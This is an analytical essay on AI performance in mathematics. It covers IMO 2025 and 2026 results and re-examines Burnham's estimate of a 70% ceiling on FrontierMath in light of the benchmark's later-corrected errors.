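These failures support Burnham's view of the public model but are weaker evidence about the gold-medal version, which Epoch AI did not test. The evaluation also found that Deep Think's reliability on olympiad proofs did not extend to citing research. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried it on eight research problems, and in six it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result.

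In August, Burnham had written that the LLMs ground through P2, the geometry problem, but Epoch AI later distinguished between their solutions. OpenAI's relied entirely on coordinates, while Google's mostly used more abstract geometric arguments, such as finding four points that lie on the same circle. Epoch AI suggested that Google might have trained Deep Think on data from AlphaGeometry, which uses arguments of that kind. If so, the more conceptual style may not extend beyond geometry.

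Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve computer programs over many rounds, also made some progress on the 2025 P6. In November 2025, it found the best arrangement of tiles after researchers gave it a hint. This is only half of the problem, because a full solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the January 2026 version of Deep Think did much better than the gold-medal version on olympiad-level problems, scoring about 90% when graded by human experts.

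### Perfect scores in 2026

After the 2025 contest left the question of creativity open, Burnham wrote "Maybe next year." The 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai in July, was a better test. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, an LLM built by the Chinese social media company RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu), had scored 42 out of 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia.

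According to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, RedNote said that the IMO's organisers had graded its solutions. It also said that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit and without human help. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants earned full marks.

Other perfect scores came from unofficial tests. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 5 write four solutions to each problem without tools. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that a panel of three AI models had accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts then marked one solution to each problem, chosen in advance, and gave every one full marks. These results are better evidence of reliability than a single perfect paper.

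*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool maker Cline, gives scores for each problem. Cline ran eight models several times, had other AI models grade the answers, and kept each model's best score on each problem. The table shows five of the eight models and the median human scores.

| Model or group | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
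| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Human median | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

The exact scores may not be reliable, since the investor Deedy Das also tested Kimi K3 and reported 42 points, seven more than Cline did. Even so, the 2026 problems separated strong models from weaker ones, whereas the 2025 problems had not separated the gold-medal systems from one another.

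P3 and P6 were also hard for people. According to the IMO (2026) results, the median contestant scored 0 on both, and even the second-place US team earned only 27 of 42 points on P3 and 30 on P6. The gold cutoff fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29, another sign that the contest was harder.

P3 is closer than P6 to the kind of problem Burnham had hoped for. In the IMO's published text, two players take turns marking points on a stick, cut it at every mark and then take turns claiming the pieces. The solver must work out how much of the stick the first player can be sure of getting. As with the Turbo puzzle, the solver has to make sense of an unfamiliar game. P6 requires a proof about an infinite sequence whose terms depend on common divisors.

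The perfect scores of 42 show that AI could now solve hard olympiad problems, which the 2025 medals had not shown. They don't establish whether any solution was creative in Burnham's sense, because graders award points for correct proofs however the solver finds them. A model could in principle have solved the stick game by checking very many cases. Burnham's own test for creativity would be to compare the proofs with the organisers' solutions.

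By late 2026, AI had long since passed the limits of the 2025 models and was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. In August, Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had used an internal model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

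## Was 70% of FrontierMath the limit for the models of October 2025?

In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Burnham estimated that the models of October 2025 could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, even with unlimited attempts. That may have been true of the benchmark at the time, but about 43% of its problems turned out to contain errors. The limit was probably higher for problems without errors. GPT-5, one of the models he studied, later solved 55% of the corrected benchmark in a single run.

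### The benchmark and its funding

Expert mathematicians wrote the 350 problems in v1, the original version of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the 50 in Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Twelve problems are public. Burnham's estimate covered the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

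A model can run Python code while it works. It submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an exact expression. The score depends only on the answer, with one point if it is right and none otherwise, whereas IMO graders also mark the reasoning.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of v1, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the rest, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the material OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results are not evidence that access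 raised the scores, though a small effect could go undetected in samples of this size.

### Why count a problem solved only once?

The best single run Burnham had seen scored 29%, which he thought was the right number for anyone who wanted to use a model on such problems. But a model that solves a problem once in thirty tries can evidently produce the ideas needed, and a later model may produce them reliably. Counting every problem solved at least once therefore gives some idea of what later models will be able to solve. This works only because FrontierMath answers are very hard to guess, whereas enough random tries would solve every problem on a multiple-choice test.

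Pass@N is the share of problems a model solves at least once in N tries. Earlier experiments on other benchmarks had suggested that it grows linearly with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of N adds the same number of percentage points. If that held for FrontierMath, a model would solve every problem given enough tries. GPT-5 gained 5.4 points from its first doubling. At that rate, it would have gone from 29% to 100% in about 13 doublings, or roughly 9,000 tries.

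Burnham ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times to find out. He also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web. OpenAI had conducted those runs and Epoch AI had graded them.

| Runs | GPT-5, solved at least once | Gain in points | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – | 27% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
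| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | No data | No data |

Each doubling added less than the one before, by about 1 point on average. If GPT-5's gains kept shrinking by 1 point, the next doubling would add 0.5 points and later ones nothing. Burnham allowed for gains continuing somewhat longer and guessed that GPT-5 would never pass 50%. If each gain were instead about 70% of the previous one, as the last few roughly were, all further doublings together would add 3.5 points and GPT-5 would end just below 50%, consistent with his guess.

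Because of a bug, the runs used GPT-5's medium reasoning setting instead of the high one he had intended. On the standard test the two settings scored 25% and 27%, and he didn't expect the change to affect his conclusions.

As a check, he picked ten problems at random from those that no model had ever solved and had GPT-5 try each one 100 more times. It solved none. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could have solved a large share of the unsolved problems with another 100 tries each, but ten is a small sample. If it could have solved a fifth of them, a random sample of ten would still have included none of those about one time in ten.

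The check is also poor at detecting problems that a model solves very rarely. Burnham gave the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 1,024 tries, and would need 709 tries for an even chance of solving it once. He would still have called that problem "within reach". Even if all ten problems had been like this, the 1,000 extra tries would have had about a 38% chance of solving none of them.

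### All the runs on record

Burnham then pooled all 127 FrontierMath runs that Epoch AI had on record and called the result "pass@the-kitchen-sink". Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

| Group of runs | Number of runs | Solved at least once | Problems no other group solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Standard tests of various models | 52 | 37% | 7 |
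| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Models from different companies mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 had been solved by at least two of the six groups, and the 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one new problem. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, adding 14. Burnham attributed this to its web search, since some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results.

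### How 57% became 70%

The 70% is an estimate of where this pooled figure would end up if people kept running all of these models. Burnham built it in steps:

1. The recorded runs had already solved 57%.
2. ChatGPT Agent's last gain was 4 points, so gains that kept shrinking by 1 point would add 3, 2 and 1 more, or 6 in total. With the small remainder for GPT-5, he counted 7 points, which made 64%.
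3. He had no comparable curve for the other models. He assumed that they had as much left to give as ChatGPT Agent, another 6 points, which made 70%.

He then estimated how many of the remaining 30% were sound problems that the models could not solve. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. To be safe, Burnham assumed that 10% were faulty and subtracted them all from the 30%. This left 20% of FrontierMath as sound but probably out of reach.

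Some of these guesses make the limit higher than necessary. Burnham assumed that no two groups of models would solve the same new problems, although the problems they had already solved overlapped heavily. The 6 points for the other models are also generous, since those models had solved only 13 problems that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had.

The weakest step is the extrapolation for ChatGPT Agent, which was still making large gains at the end of its data. A pattern in which each gain is 83% of the previous one fits its figures about as well. Under that pattern, further runs would add about 20 points instead of 6. Other models had already solved the problems behind at most 8 of those 20 points, so the rest of Burnham's steps would give a total well above 70%.

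Burnham noted that slow growth need not stop. The logarithm of a logarithm, for example, flattens so much that it seems to have stopped rising, but it grows without limit. Ten months later, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) called it "vexing" that nobody was sure whether AI could do any task given enough thinking. If passing 70% would take millions of runs, 70% is a limit in practice, at least until runs become much cheaper.

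### The errors in the benchmark

The assumption that 10% of the problems were faulty was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It released a corrected version, v2, on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5, so 128 problems, or about 43%, had been faulty.

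Burnham's subtraction no longer works with this figure, because taking 70% and then 43% from 100% gives minus 13%. There were too many faulty problems for all of them to be among the 30% he thought were out of reach, as he had assumed they were.

The negative number doesn't show that the models could solve every sound problem, because that depends on where the faulty problems were. If they were spread evenly, 43% of the out-of-reach problems were faulty, and sound problems out of reach made up about 17% of the benchmark, close to Burnham's 20%. That share could range from zero, if every out-of-reach problem was faulty, to 30%, if none was.

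The same uncertainty applies to the 125 problems that no run had solved. Even if all ten public problems were faulty, at least 118 of the private ones were too, so possibly no more than seven of the 125 were sound. Without a count of the faulty problems among them, we can't tell from the October study how many sound problems were beyond the models.

Problems with errors would tend to end up in that group, because a model that reasons correctly about a misstated problem will usually get a different answer from the recorded one. Epoch AI found this on one of the public problems, where several models had correctly answered the question as written. But a model can also read a flawed problem as its author intended and be marked correct.

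### GPT-5 on the corrected problems

The October 2025 models' scores on v2 are better evidence. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* gives GPT-5 a score of 55% on Tiers 1 to 3, up from 29% on v1. Both runs allowed the model the same amount of text, and the reasoning setting had changed the v1 score by only 2 points, so the corrections probably explain most of the rise. The single run on v2 did almost as well as all 127 runs on v1 combined.

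If GPT-5 had failed every faulty problem on v1, its 29% score there would mean it solved 51% of the sound ones. That is close to the 55% it scored on v2, so in a typical run GPT-5 probably got almost no credit for faulty problems. Most of the 125 unsolved problems were therefore likely faulty. This inference assumes that the corrected problems are about as hard as the others, and some faulty problems may still have been solved by luck across 127 runs.

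It also gives another explanation for the flattening curves. If a benchmark contains many problems that no correct reasoning can solve, any model's score will level off well below 100%. The ten problems that GPT-5 failed to solve in 100 more attempts each may have been faulty.

On this account, the 134 problems that GPT-5 solved over its 32 runs were about 80% of the sound ones, so the 70% estimate was too low for sound problems, even for GPT-5 alone. Running GPT-5 another 32 times on v2 would test this directly.

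### Later models

The table gives single-run scores on the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Scores on v1 and v2 are not comparable.

| Model | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given | 87% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's v1 score is a little low for other reasons. It lost up to 7% of the problems to technical failures, and it was allowed a tenth as much text as later models.

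GPT-5.4 Pro set its v1 record in March 2026. Its v2 score comes from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. The model scored 32 points higher on v2, which again shows how much the errors had held scores down. When v2 came out in June, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In September, OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, and the best Tier 4 score on Epoch AI's list is now 100%. A perfect score suggests that few errors remain in that tier, since a model would be unlikely to match a wrong answer.

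Epoch AI had projected that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026, in a report on what AI might look like in 2030. Burnham found this believable because models had already solved 57% of the problems at one time or another, so better reliability alone would take them most of the way. The projection came true on v2, where Fable 5 scored well above 70% by mid-June and GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March, also passed 70%. But the projection was for v1, where only about 57% of the problems were sound. A model could have reached 70% on v1 only by matching the recorded answers to many faulty problems.

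Burnham's estimate was about the models that existed in October 2025, so only the new scores of those models count against it. The scores of later models don't refute it, because a model released in 2026 could solve 87% even if its predecessors could never have passed 70%.

### Reliability or new problems?

Burnham also proposed a test for when a model reached 70%. Gains that came entirely from problems some model had solved before would show only better reliability, but if many came from problems no model had solved, he would call that "a meaningful advance in capability".

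The published scores for Tiers 1 to 3 don't settle this. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on v1 is about 145 problems, fewer than the 165 that earlier models had already solved, so every problem it solved could be among those 165. Epoch AI did not say how many were newly solved when it announced the record. The v2 scores are even harder to use, because a corrected problem is in effect a new one, and the October runs don't show whether earlier models could have solved it.

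The figures for Tier 4 of v1 are better. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% (9 problems) to 31% (15 problems). Models had previously solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of these and 4 that no model had solved before. Those 4 account for most of the six-problem increase, so by Burnham's test this was mostly a gain in capability.

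GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18 problems, three more than GPT-5.2 Pro, but only one that no model had solved before, so the gain looks more like better reliability than new ability. Epoch AI found that the model had apparently solved that one using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work.

Burnham's test counts each newly solved problem equally, however the model solved it. The mathematician Jay Pantone found that models' solutions to two Tier 4 problems were valid but took numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Joel Hass, whose problem GPT-5.2 Pro was among the first to solve, responded by suggesting a harder version, and the model solved that too. Hass's case is much better evidence of a new ability than Pantone's.

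### Burnham on what should replace such benchmarks

By May 2026, Burnham considered benchmarks like FrontierMath outdated. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he described the usual recipe as text-only tasks that human experts can do in several hours, with easily graded answers, and called it "now obsolete". He recommended dropping at least one of these features. Tasks could instead involve images, take much longer, have answers that only people can judge, or be too hard for any human expert.

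He cited the 2025 IMO as an early success of the third kind, because its markers had decades of practice judging proofs. This is consistent with his low opinion of the medals as evidence, since good marking doesn't help much if the problems are too easy or too hard to tell systems apart.

In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast from the same month, Burnham said that a benchmark is useful even if models saturate it, or score close to the maximum, on the day it is released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

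For mathematics, he favoured problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems are of this kind, and models must prove or disprove them in Lean, so an incorrect reference answer can't affect the result. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none.

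Here too, GPT-6 Astra solved more problems over many runs than in a single run. With repeated attempts, larger budgets and varied set-ups, it solved five of the 68 at least once. It solved two of the five every time, but two others only once in three attempts. The attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the single run. Most of the other problems had two to five attempts each, too few to show where the number solved would level off.
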